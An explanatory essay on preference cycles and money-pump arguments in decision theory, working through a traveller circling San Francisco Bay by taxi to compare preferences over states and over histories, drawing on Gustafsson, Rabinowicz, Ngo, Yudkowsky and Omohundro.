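# Preference cycles over states and over histories: when going in circles is irrational

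## What is a preference cycle, and what does it rank?

Decision theory studies how the preferences, beliefs and choices of an agent, meaning a person or anything else that chooses among options, should fit together. One of its basic requirements is that preferences should not form a cycle. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C has a preference cycle. The best-known objection to such preferences is practical. A person who starts with A will pay a little to exchange it for B, then pay again to exchange B for C, and again to get A back, ending up with what they had at the start but less money. Philosophers and economists call this the money-pump argument.

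The argument assumes that the person has returned to where they started, which depends on what their preferences rank. If they rank states of the world at a moment, then A at the end is the same as A at the beginning, except that the person has less money. If they rank whole courses of events, the round trip is itself one of the options, and a person might want it and be glad to pay for it.

### A lap around San Francisco Bay

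A much-repeated example comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who used it in talks about self-improving AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. The driver keeps going in circles, using up time and fuel. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro set the same cycle in Memphis, New York and Chicago. Yudkowsky retold the story with taxis in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and Ngo gave each ride a price and reversed the direction of travel in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

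Ngo's version is the easiest to work with. A traveller starts in San Francisco (A) and pays 50 dollars to go to San Jose (B), another 50 to go to Berkeley (C), and another 50 to return to San Francisco. She is then 150 dollars poorer, and each further lap costs her the same. At every stop she could have stayed for free. Ngo notes that the dollars stand for anything the agent values. If she didn't care about money or anything else the rides use up, it wouldn't be puzzling that she spends it.

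### Preferences in a ring

The basic relation in most formal treatments is weak preference: the agent finds one thing at least as good as another. Strict preference is weak preference in one direction only. Where it holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists asymmetry among the properties that people usually take to belong to the very meaning of strict preference: if she prefers B to A, she does not also prefer A to B. With the sign ≻ for "is strictly preferred to", the traveller's preferences among the cities are

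B ≻ A, C ≻ B, A ≻ C.

Transitivity also requires that an agent who prefers C to B and B to A prefer C to A. The traveller violates this requirement. Given transitivity, her first two preferences imply C ≻ A, and asymmetry then rules out her third, A ≻ C.

Some preference cycles are weaker because they include indifference. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent at every step and still prefer the unsweetened cup to the last one. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences counts this as a cycle because its definition requires only one strict link. The traveller's cycle is stronger, since every link is a strict preference worth 50 dollars to her.

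An example by Schumm, retold in the same entry, suggests that someone can form such a cycle without being muddled. A shopper is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier, and she has no preference between their green balls or between their blue balls. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball alone. Each comparison is sensible on its own. Somebody who compares cities by weather, food and company could arrive at the traveller's cycle in the same way. Because the example is about actual shoppers, it does not settle whether an ideally rational agent could keep such preferences.

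A utility function assigns a number to each thing the agent ranks, so that whatever she prefers gets the higher number. No such function fits the traveller. She prefers B to A, so u(B) would have to exceed u(A); for the same reason u(C) would have to exceed u(B), and u(A) would have to exceed u(C). In one line:

u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A).

No utility function can represent a preference cycle, because each option would have to score higher than itself. If San Francisco scores 1, San Jose 2 and Berkeley 3, then preferring San Francisco to Berkeley requires San Francisco to score more than 3. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a finite set of options has a utility function whenever the agent's weak preferences are transitive and cover every pair. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so without the cycle, scores of 1, 2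 and 300 would represent a preference for Berkeley over San Jose over San Francisco just as well as 1, 2 and 3.

So far, the only problem is that some preferences don't fit a piece of mathematics, and the traveller could dismiss that. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself. He imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and asks why this person should care that no scores fit. He answers that the eater will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, ending up with the mushroom slice again and one penny less. He adds that the argument doesn't show that any topping is better than another. Three toppings can be ranked consistently in at least six ways, and any of these rankings would keep the eater from paying to go in circles.

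### What the theorem leaves open

The best-known result connecting consistent preferences with utility is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, a lottery being any assignment of probabilities to a set of outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
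- Transitivity: if she finds a second lottery at least as good as a first, and a third at least as good as the second, she finds the third at least as good as the first.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between a worse and a better one, some mixture of the worse and the better is exactly as good to her as the one between.
- Independence: if she finds one lottery at least as good as another, she still does so after each gets the same chance of being replaced by the same third lottery.

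An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function on the outcomes represents her as maximising expected utility, that is, as ranking lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Continuity and independence matter only when there is risk, and the traveller faces none because her taxis always arrive. She also has a definite preference between any two of the cities, so her preferences are complete. The only axiom that matters to her case is therefore transitivity.

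The theorem is about preferences over "outcomes", and an outcome can be anything, provided that exactly one of the outcomes comes about and the preferences are those the agent has at a single time. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory explains the construction with holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and a holiday lasts for days, so it is hardly a momentary condition of the world. Ngo makes the general point that no coherence theorem (his name for results of this family) requires an agent's utility function to range over momentary conditions rather than whole courses of events. Anyone who wants to restrict it to momentary conditions needs a separate argument.

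### The same lap as states and as a history

A world-state, or state for short, is how the world is at one moment, described in as much detail as matters to the preferences in question. (In his theory of choice, Savage used "state" to mean a feature of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain.) On this reading, the lap is a series of visits. The traveller is in San Francisco, then San Jose, then Berkeley, then San Francisco again, and at each stop she compares the city she is in with the next one.

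If her preferences also take account of money, the description of a state has to include it. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences does this for a stamp collector who trades stamps in a circle, writing each state as a pair: the stamp she holds and the cents she has paid. In the same notation, with dollars instead of cents, the traveller passes through ⟨A, 0⟩, ⟨B, 50⟩, ⟨C, 100⟩ and ⟨A, 150⟩. She acts on three preferences, for ⟨B, 50⟩ over ⟨A, 0⟩, ⟨C, 100⟩ over ⟨B, 50⟩, and ⟨A, 150⟩ over ⟨C, 100⟩. These rank four different states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 from least to most preferred. The preferences form a cycle only if we add a fourth, which she never gets to act on, for being in San Francisco with the 150 dollars over being there without them. Hardly anyone would doubt that she has this preference, but her rides don't show it.

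A history is a whole course of events from start to finish, including the order of the states and what the agent paid. (Ngo's word is "world-trajectory".) Described this way, the lap is a single item in a list of possible journeys, of which these are a few:

| Journey from San Francisco | Ends in | Fares paid |
|---|---|---|
| Stay there | A | 0 dollars |
| Ride to B and stop | B | 50 dollars |
| Ride to B, then C, and stop | C | 100 dollars |
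| Ride to B, C and A, and stop | A | 150 dollars |
| Ride the whole lap twice | A | 300 dollars |

Someone who ranks the journeys on this list may put the single lap first. A utility function that assigns 1 to that lap and 0 to every other journey can represent her preferences. The ranking contains no cycle, although the journey at the top is circular. She does not prefer San Jose to San Francisco in any sense that would make her set off again tomorrow. She wanted one trip round the Bay, and now that she has had it, she has no interest in another.

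Preferences over histories can also be cyclic. A person could prefer one ride to none, two rides to one, and no rides to two. Transitivity rules out this cycle among journeys just as it rules out a cycle among cities. The two readings differ in whether the cycle is made up of states or histories, and in how many outcomes occur. The traveller reaches a new state at every stop but completes only one history, and each ride helps determine which one. Ngo therefore offers two definitions of coherent behaviour, one for each reading.

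Omohundro's talks contain both readings. When he explains what is wrong with circular preferences, he objects that the agent never improves its "actual state", which suggests a ranking of states. But in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) defines the utility function over "possible futures", and his sample utility function for a chess program is the number of games it wins in a given future. That number depends on what happens over a stretch of time, so it can't be determined from a single moment unless someone has kept a record of the wins.

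### Circular behaviour, circular preferences and loss

Many agents go round in circles without having cyclic preferences. A courier who collects a parcel in San Jose, delivers it in Berkeley and goes home makes the same circuit as the traveller, and so does someone who visits two unfamiliar cities and comes back knowing more about them. Ngo warns in a note that any such scouting trip would look incoherent if the description of states left out the agent's memories. Omohundro gives dogs that chase their tails as an example of animals caught in a loop, but an onlooker sees only the circling, and the dog may enjoy the chase.

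Preferences can be circular even if the traveller never moves. If no taxi comes, or if she has only 40 dollars on her, she stays in San Francisco, and her preferences among the cities are as circular as before. This treats preference as a judgement that explains choices, which is how most philosophers and decision theorists understand it, according to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory. Many economists favour "revealed preference", the view that a preference is just a pattern in what the agent chooses or would choose. Even on that view, the pattern may include choices that nobody has yet offered her.

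Losing resources is different from going in a circle. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". The courier spends 150 dollars on fares, but she comes out ahead if the client pays her 200. A system can also be exploited without going in a circle. A passenger wastes 50 dollars if she pays for a taxi to San Jose when a free ride was waiting beside it and she had no reason to prefer the taxi. Omohundro's other standard case is a set of bets, each of which the gambler willingly accepts, that together lose him money however the roulette wheel spins.

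In the money-pump argument, circular preferences lead the traveller to make the lap, and the lap leaves her worse off by her own values. An onlooker at the taxi rank has to reason in the other direction, from the rides and fares to what she wants. Suppose the onlooker knows only that she left San Francisco, paid three fares of 50 dollars, and is back in San Francisco asking about a taxi to San Jose. Which further facts about the traveller would make the lap a mistake?

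## How does a money pump work against preferences over states?

Circling the Bay is a mistake if the traveller's preferences among the cities form a cycle and she would also rather keep her 150 dollars. Philosophers have made money pump arguments like this since 1955, at first using an example about university jobs.

### Three contracts on a desk

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr S. who can become a full professor at a salary of 5,000 dollars, an associate professor at 5,500 or an assistant professor at 6,000. He prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank means more to him than the extra 500 dollars. But he prefers assistant professor to full professor, because the extra 1,000 dollars outweighs the difference in rank.

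Their main complaint about Mr S. is that he cannot make a rational choice, not that he will lose money. They take a choice to be rational when the chooser prefers nothing else on offer, but whichever job Mr S. takes, he would rather have one of the others. They then describe a cynical department head who collects bribes from him, an idea the paper credits to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. For 25 dollars, the department head lets Mr S. have the associate post instead of the assistant one, and for another 25, the full professorship. The story ends as Mr S. walks off satisfied and the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr S. would rather be an assistant professor.

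In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor starts with an offer of the full professorship. The dean sells him the assistant post for 20 dollars, then the associate post for 20, then the full professorship for 20. The professor now has the contract he started with and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean is offering him the assistant post again.

Gustafsson isn't sure that Davidson and colleagues meant to show anyone paying for what he could have kept for free. They may only have wanted to illustrate that Mr S. would regret any job he chose. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, questions whether Gustafsson's treatment is faithful to the 1955 text, and holds that a money pump has to be spread out over time. Whoever is right about the text, paying 60 dollars for a contract one already had seems to me harder to defend than having no best option, because someone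 with no best option can still choose by a less demanding rule.

### Running the pump on the three cities

A driver offers the traveller three rides in turn, from San Francisco (A) to San Jose (B), from there to Berkeley (C), and then back to San Francisco. Each ride costs 50 dollars, and she prefers each destination to the place she is leaving by more than that, so she accepts all three. She ends up back in San Francisco with 150 dollars less. Gustafsson calls this outcome a souring of A, written A-minus, meaning that it is just like A except that it is worse in one respect she cares about.

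She doesn't have to pay for every swap. In Gustafsson's standard version, the first two swaps are free and she pays only for the last. The pizza eater in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also pays for only one swap. Yudkowsky calls this a "dominated strategy" because keeping the slice would have been strictly better. Some people may have real preferences about pizza but not care enough to pay a penny for them, so he suggests they think of a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down.

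So far the traveller has considered only the next ride, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Having a plan doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the first two rides are free and, before setting out, she considers all the possible outcomes: San Francisco with her money, San Jose, Berkeley, or San Francisco with less money. None of these is best, since for each one there is another she prefers. Gustafsson therefore tries a weaker rule, under which she must avoid an option only if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she ranks below it. The rule excludes San Francisco with less money. The only option she ranks below it is Berkeley, and she prefers San Francisco with all her money to both. The other three options remain permissible.

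So she may set out for Berkeley, meaning to stay there. When she arrives, the driver offers to take her home for 50 dollars. San Francisco with all her money is no longer available, and she prefers San Francisco with less money to Berkeley, so she goes home. Gustafsson calls this naive choice: she picks an acceptable plan without asking whether she will keep to it. (Whether she could save herself by keeping to it regardless, as advocates of resolute choice propose, is a separate question.)

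### Writing the money into the state

Let w be the sum the traveller starts with, and write each state as a city and the money she has left. Her preferences are then:

1. ⟨B, w − 50⟩ ≻ ⟨A, w⟩
2. ⟨C, w − 100⟩ ≻ ⟨B, w − 50⟩
3. ⟨A, w − 150⟩ ≻ ⟨C, w − 100⟩
4. ⟨A, w⟩ ≻ ⟨A, w − 150⟩

The three on which she acts fit a utility function by themselves, since she never returns to the same state. With the fourth, the function would have to satisfy

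u(A, w) < u(B, w − 50) < u(C, w − 100) < u(A, w − 150) < u(A, w),

and no number is smaller than itself. The contradiction therefore depends on the premise that she would rather have more money than less in the same place.

Without that premise, the rides are consistent. For example, an heiress might want to be rid of her fortune, so that her utility is the number of dollars she has spent so far. She has the first three preferences but lacks the fourth, and she will happily go round the Bay until the money is gone. Gustafsson says in a note that there is "no special relationship between money and rationality", and that people who don't prefer having more money can freely lose it without being irrational.

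The list also makes a smaller assumption, that the traveller is still willing to pay 50 dollars for the third ride after spending 100 on the first two. If she set out with 160 dollars, she might well decide in Berkeley that she would rather keep her last 60. She would then have preferences 1, 2 and 4 but not 3, and these three do not contradict one another. An exploiter can avoid this problem by charging less, as long as there is some price at which she still prefers to take each ride.

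### Seeing the offers coming

The professor in the dean's office may not know, when he pays the first 20 dollars, that the dean has two more contracts to sell him. Gustafsson thinks a money pump is convincing only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality.

Suppose, then, that the traveller knows everything. A taxi will offer to take her from San Francisco to San Jose. If she accepts, another will offer to take her on to Berkeley, and if she accepts that, a third will offer to take her home. Each ride costs 50 dollars, and if she declines one there will be no more. She can now use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from there:

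- In Berkeley she would take the taxi home, since she prefers ⟨A, w − 150⟩ to ⟨C, w − 100⟩.
- In San Jose she knows this, so going on to Berkeley really means finishing in San Francisco with 150 dollars less. She prefers to stay in San Jose with 50 dollars less, and declines.
- In San Francisco she knows that she would stop in San Jose. She prefers ⟨B, w − 50⟩ to ⟨A, w⟩, so she accepts.

Because she looks ahead, she takes the first ride, refuses the second, and finishes in San Jose. She has spent 50 dollars, but she couldn't have got there for free, so the standard pump fails.

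The second step uses a comparison that isn't among the four preferences, between ⟨B, w − 50⟩ and ⟨A, w − 150⟩. It would follow from transitivity, but we can hardly assume transitivity in someone with a preference cycle. Still, it would be very odd to pay 50 dollars to leave San Francisco and then prefer being back there with another 100 dollars gone. Gustafsson makes the corresponding assumption in his version. Her position is still somewhat uncomfortable. She would rather be in Berkeley than in San Jose, but she sends away a taxi that would take her there at a price she would pay, because she knows that she wouldn't stay.

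### Taxis that keep coming

She escapes only because a refusal ends the offers. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, devised a pump that works against people who use backward induction by having the exploiter repeat an offer that the victim has refused. Gustafsson presents it with three offers in all.

In the traveller's case, taxis could leave each city for the next at nine, noon and three for a fare of 50 dollars, and she could let one go and wait for the next. She will take the three o'clock taxi wherever she is, because she prefers moving to the next city to staying put, even after paying the fare. If she is in San Jose at noon, riding takes her to Berkeley and then home at three, while waiting means finishing in Berkeley. She prefers ⟨A, w − 150⟩ to ⟨C, w − 100⟩, so she would ride. If she is still in San Francisco at noon, riding means finishing in Berkeley and waiting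 means finishing in San Jose, and she would ride then too.

So at nine, taking the taxi leads to San Francisco with 150 dollars less, and waiting leads to Berkeley with 100 dollars less. She prefers the first outcome, so she gets in and makes the whole lap, having foreseen all of it. Each comparison she makes is one of the three preferences the short-sighted traveller acted on, so the calculation doesn't require the extra assumption about San Jose.

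The argument's weak point is its reliance on what she predicts she would do after a mistake. Suppose she believes that if she took the nine o'clock taxi, she would act irrationally in San Jose and not take the other two. She then expects to finish in San Jose if she takes the first taxi and in Berkeley if she waits, so she waits. Given that belief, taking the nine o'clock taxi would be irrational, so she predicts acting irrationally in San Jose only if she has already acted irrationally. To rule the belief out, we would have to say that rationality requires her to expect to act rationally even after she has failed to do so. Gustafsson finds that implausible, and he seems right.

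### Paying to stay put

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, got round the difficulty in 2020 by moving the payment to the front. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the traveller is in San Francisco and a dispatcher tells her exactly what is coming. She can pay 50 dollars to stay where she is. If she declines, he will offer her a free ride to Berkeley. If she declines that, he will offer her a free ride to San Jose, and if she declines that as well, she stays in San Francisco and keeps her money. Accepting any of the offers ends the matter. (Gustafsson's own ring runs the other way, so his B and C have changed places here.)

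| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines, she expects | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay 50 dollars to stay | ⟨A, w − 50⟩ | ⟨C, w⟩ | Accept |
| Second: free ride to Berkeley | ⟨C, w⟩ | ⟨B, w⟩ | Accept, if it came to that |
| Third: free ride to San Jose | ⟨B, w⟩ | ⟨A, w⟩ | Accept, if it came to that |

The reasoning starts from the bottom row. At the third offer, she would choose between San Jose and San Francisco, both with all her money, and she prefers San Jose. So if she declined Berkeley at the second offer, she would end up with San Jose, and she prefers Berkeley. If she declined the first offer, she would therefore end up with Berkeley. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley by at least 50 dollars, so she pays. She could have had San Francisco for nothing by declining all three offers.

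Here she loses money because of her cyclic preferences without ever leaving the taxi rank, so the argument no longer needs the journey from its popular form. It still needs the premise about money, since paying 50 dollars to stay in San Francisco is a loss only because she prefers ⟨A, w⟩ to ⟨A, w − 50⟩.

Because the payment comes first, accepting leaves her with no further choices whenever backward induction prescribes it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore drop the assumption that she would trust herself after a mistake. They need only assume that she is rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at points she can reach without acting irrationally. They argue by contradiction.

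Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. Then at the second offer she would expect to take the ride to San Jose if she got that far, so declining Berkeley would amount to choosing San Jose over it. That is irrational given her preferences, so she can't reach the third offer without an irrational refusal on the way. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. The irrational refusal must then be the refusal of Berkeley, so rationality requires her to accept Berkeley, and at the first offer she can expect to do so. But then declining the first offer amounts to choosing Berkeley over San Francisco with 50 dollars less, which is also irrational. Declining the first offer is therefore irrational either way, and she has to pay.

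The same design works for a ring of any length. The exploiter first sells the victim the right to keep what she has, then offers her the other options for free, starting with the one just below hers and going down. If her preferences stay the same when every option comes with the same small bonus, such as a penny, Gustafsson can extend the series until she pays over a million dollars. He doesn't think the amount matters, since any payment for something she could have kept for free is enough for his argument.

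Gustafsson accepts that the traveller's payment seems rational given her preferences. At the first offer, she can't make her later self refuse both rides, so she can't really get San Francisco for free. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because only her own later choices would prevent her from getting San Francisco for free, and she would make those choices because her preferences are cyclic.

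Brian Hedden has compared such an agent to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each act rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises because the players want different things, whereas the traveller has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she has chosen before. One would therefore expect her to do better than they do. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but Rabinowicz, who builds money pumps himself, questioned in a 2000 paper whether exploitability must count as proof of irrationality. He compared a preference cycle with a different failing, a mismatch between someone's present probabilities and those she expects to have later, which a persistent bookmaker can also exploit.

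### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the premises of the upfront pump, which makes it easier to see where someone who likes her preference cycle could resist. There are six:

- Unexploitability: it is irrational to follow a plan that gets you a soured version of something when you know the whole set-up and could have had the unsoured version by walking away from every offer. This premise turns a loss of 50 dollars into a failure of rationality.
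- Unidimensional continuity: if you strictly prefer X to Y, you also prefer some soured version of X to Y. This guarantees that there is a price the traveller will pay, and so excludes the person who escapes by never paying for anything.
- Limited backward induction: at points you can reach without irrational choices, you choose rationally and expect to go on doing so at other such points. This gets the traveller from her preferences to her payment.
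- Decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. At the third offer she compares San Jose with San Francisco, and the fact that she has already turned down Berkeley makes no difference.
- Preferential invulnerability: if some possible situation would force you, because of your preferences, to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. This extends the verdict from the dispatcher's customers to people who will never meet him.
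- The possibility of the set-up: the series of offers could actually occur. The previous premise covers only possible situations, so without this one it has nothing to apply to.

Defenders of resolute choice reject separability. Under another proposal, called self-regulation, an agent avoids options that could lead her somewhere she wouldn't have chosen at the outset. This proposal challenges the use of backward induction, but the limited form of backward induction is still a modest assumption and remains in use. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct pumps against people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse, again without assuming that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

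Continuity is a stronger assumption than it seems. Someone might care only about things that come in smallest units, such as whole cents or just noticeable differences in pleasure, and she might not prefer X to Y strongly enough to give up even one unit for it. Gustafsson's fallback is to have the exploiter sell her a lottery between X and the soured version of X instead of charging her a price. The exploiter then makes money only some of the time, but he risks nothing.

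Whether a money pump can be set up depends on what the preferences are about. Gustafsson discusses people whose preferences among three populations form a cycle. The first population is large and very happy, the second adds a great many people whose lives are just worth living, and the third contains all the same people as the second, but everyone's life is barely worth living. Suppose each person could have come into existence only through the exact chain of causes that produced her. Then no exploiter could arrange the offers, because different routes through them would produce different additional people. Gustafsson doubts this view, since nobody believes the same about how a person dies. Preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley don't raise this problem. A more general way to avoid the money pump is to divide outcomes more finely, so that San Francisco after refusing a free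 ride is a different outcome from San Francisco before refusing it. Gustafsson needs a further principle to rule that out.

All these pumps also hold the victim's preferences fixed. Davidson and colleagues would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr S. if they had learned that he changed his mind about two of the jobs along the way. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo observes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A traveller who stops wanting to leave San Francisco halfway through the dispatcher's offers has done nothing wrong, but her change of mind doesn't justify the preferences she started with. Gustafsson says that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to keep her 50 dollars, the argument has succeeded.

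### If nobody is there to exploit her

A real dispatcher is unlikely to charge people for staying where they are, so the traveller might reply that she will never meet one who does and may as well keep her preferences. Gustafsson answers that there is "no rational luck". Luck may determine whether she ever loses the 50 dollars, but whether she is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Preferential invulnerability is a principle that expresses this idea.

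The answer works only because he claims so little. He says outright that the argument doesn't aim to show that preferences without cycles are useful, or that preference cycles are likely to have bad effects. So someone with cyclic preferences can't use the upfront pump to judge how likely her cycle is to cost her anything. He does reject one practical consolation, the suggestion that competition among exploiters would drive down the price. He replies that competition would reduce what each exploiter earns, but the victims would still lose their money.

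Yudkowsky has a different reply, which does appeal to a loss. He says in a note that the penny in the pizza story can stand for the time the eater spent moving slices around. Nobody else gained that time, but the eater could have turned it into something he wanted. Omohundro's driver also circles without an adversary, and Omohundro treats exploitation by others as an additional danger. He concedes that markets and natural selection put pressure only on the irrationalities that competitors are currently exploiting. But he expects a self-improving AI to look for every vulnerability in itself, provided that removing them doesn't take too many resources.

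The objection that the traveller wastes money on fares works if she is short-sighted. If she looks ahead and gets only one chance at each ride, she stops in San Jose and wastes nothing. Repeated departures would send her all the way round even without an exploiter, but only under the strong form of backward induction, in which she still trusts herself after making a mistake. The upfront pump doesn't need that assumption, but it does need someone who charges her 50 dollars to stay in San Francisco when she could stay for free by waiting, which wouldn't happen through ordinary taxi services or natural events.

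Yudkowsky and Gustafsson also count different things as failures. For Yudkowsky, it is enough that some other strategy would have done strictly better. Gustafsson's premise of unexploitability is narrower and refers specifically to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. He keeps it narrow because, in some cases with an infinite series of trades, people with clearly rational preferences also end up with less than they could have had, and the broader charge would condemn them too. But the traveller takes only three taxis and a trip home, so that reason doesn't apply to her. If she really does ride round the Bay, knowing the fares and preferring to have the 150 dollars, she can't excuse herself by saying that nobody set out to cheat her.

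## Which utility functions over states rule out going in circles?

Suppose the traveller gives up her preference cycle, and a utility function over states now represents what she wants. Some utility functions over states rule out riding round the Bay, but others make the lap her best option. It depends on whether she cares only about the state she ends up in or also about the days on the way, and on whether a city is worth the same to her every day.

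### Only the last state counts

Suppose she cares only about which city she is in and how much money she has on Sunday night. In any given city, she prefers more money to less. A lap from San Francisco would take her from ⟨A, w⟩ to ⟨A, w − 150⟩, while staying home would leave her at ⟨A, w⟩, so she stays home.

The same reasoning applies to a loop in the middle of a longer journey. If she leaves San Jose on Tuesday and returns on Friday, she could have waited there until Friday, continued along the same route, and finished in the same city with more money. Her best plan therefore never includes paying to leave a city and come back to it.

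Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what an agent's preferences among journeys must be like for this kind of utility to fit them. They add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and call it path-obliviousness. It implies that two journeys with the same start and the same end are equally good. Their examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, as against figure skating, gymnastics and diving, where the judges score the whole performance. They prove that a path-oblivious agent's utility for a journey is always a difference,

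u(journey) = φ(last state) − φ(first state),

where φ is a score for each state. Leaving fares aside, a lap starts and ends in the same state, so it is worth exactly zero. With the fares written into the state, it is worth less than zero.

### A fixed value for every day

Most people also care about where they spend the days before Sunday. Suppose the traveller values a day in San Francisco at 10, a day in San Jose at 8 and a day in Berkeley at 6, each ride costs her the equivalent of 1, and she adds these values and costs together. If she moves on every day, she gets 10 + 8 + 6 − 3 = 21 over three days, an average of 7 a day, compared with 10 a day if she stays in San Francisco. Even if she starts in Berkeley, her best option in the long run is to pay one fare to San Francisco and stay there.

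The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the average of several values is never higher than the highest of them, and the fares reduce that average further.

Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for worlds with finitely many states, where the current state and action determine the next state and each action in each state has a fixed average reward. An agent who always does the same thing in the same state must eventually return to a state she has been in before, and from then on she repeats herself. Her long-run average reward is therefore the average reward around the cycle she repeats. At least one of the best rules for choosing actions leads to a simple cycle, meaning one that visits no state twice before returning to its start. This is because any other cycle can be split into simple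 ones, and its average reward is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

Staying put is a simple cycle too, with a single state in it. In this sense everybody ends up going in circles, and fixed city values with a fare on every ride make the smallest circle the best one. That conclusion needs three conditions:

- She can stay where she is. If every city turned visitors out after one night, she would do best to shuttle between San Francisco and San Jose, for an average of 9 − 1 = 8 a day. If, in addition, taxis ran only from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back, the lap would be her only option.
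- Moving costs something. This matters only where cities tie. With free rides and values of 10, 8 and 6, circling gives 8 a day, which is still less than 10. But if all three cities were worth 10, free circling would be exactly as good as staying, and it would take a fare to make it worse.
- The values don't change from day to day.

The last condition is the one that real people most often fail to meet.

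### A different city for each day

Suppose the traveller works in San Francisco, spends her weekends in San Jose and lives in Berkeley. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a three-day week with one day for each city. A city is worth 10 to her on its own day and 2 on the others, and a ride still costs 1.

| | Work day | Weekend day | Home day |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10 | 2 | 2 |
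| San Jose | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Berkeley | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If she circles, she is always in the right city and gets 10 − 1 = 9 a day. If she stays in any one city, she gets 14 over three days, or about 4.7 a day. Circling is better than staying as long as a ride costs her less than 5⅓.

She takes the same taxis, in the same order, as the traveller with the preference cycle. She prefers San Jose to San Francisco when the weekend comes, Berkeley to San Jose when it ends, and San Francisco to Berkeley when work starts. Without the times, these are the three preferences B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C. But she never has all three at once. On the weekend day, she prefers San Jose to both other cities and is indifferent between those two. Once the state includes the day, there are nine states, three worth 10 and six worth 2, and her preferences among them contain no cycle, even though she travels in a circle.

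This is still a utility function over states, since the date is part of the state of the world at a given moment. She can check a calendar without having to remember where she has been.

Preferences can depend on a bodily need, just as they can depend on the date. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her preferences intransitive, because she has eaten in the meantime.

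The three zoologists thought something similar might explain a supposed irrationality in animals. Earlier experiments had found that adding an inferior third option could change an animal's choice between two others. In their own experiments, starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. The inferior options used in training left the birds with different amounts of food overall, so differences in their choices might simply have reflected differences in hunger. Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the third option and only imitated its effect on feeding. The birds that got less food chose the larger, slower reward more often. With the third option present and feeding uncontrolled, six birds leaned the same way, though the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The researchers gave another six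 birds extra food to even out the difference in feeding, and found no shift in their choices.

The groups were small, and the experiments were about the effect of a third option rather than cycles. But the experimenters changed how much the birds had eaten and saw their choices change with it, a check the dinner story lacks. Without such a check, one could excuse any preference cycle by supposing that a new need arises at every stop.

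### When the ride itself has value

So far, rides have only been a cost, but the traveller might also enjoy them. Assume the earlier fixed values of 10, 8 and 6, a fare of 1, and enjoyment worth 5 a ride. The lap then brings her 7 + 5 = 12 a day, which is better than the 10 she gets by staying in San Francisco.

The full lap still isn't her best option, because shuttling between San Francisco and San Jose gives her 9 − 1 + 5 = 13 a day. She gets just as many rides and avoids Berkeley. If every ride pleases her equally and taxis run both ways, the full lap is never best. It is best if she enjoys the trip in only one direction, say with the Bay on her left. Shuttling then gives her a pleasant ride every other day and an average of 10.5, while the lap still gives 12.

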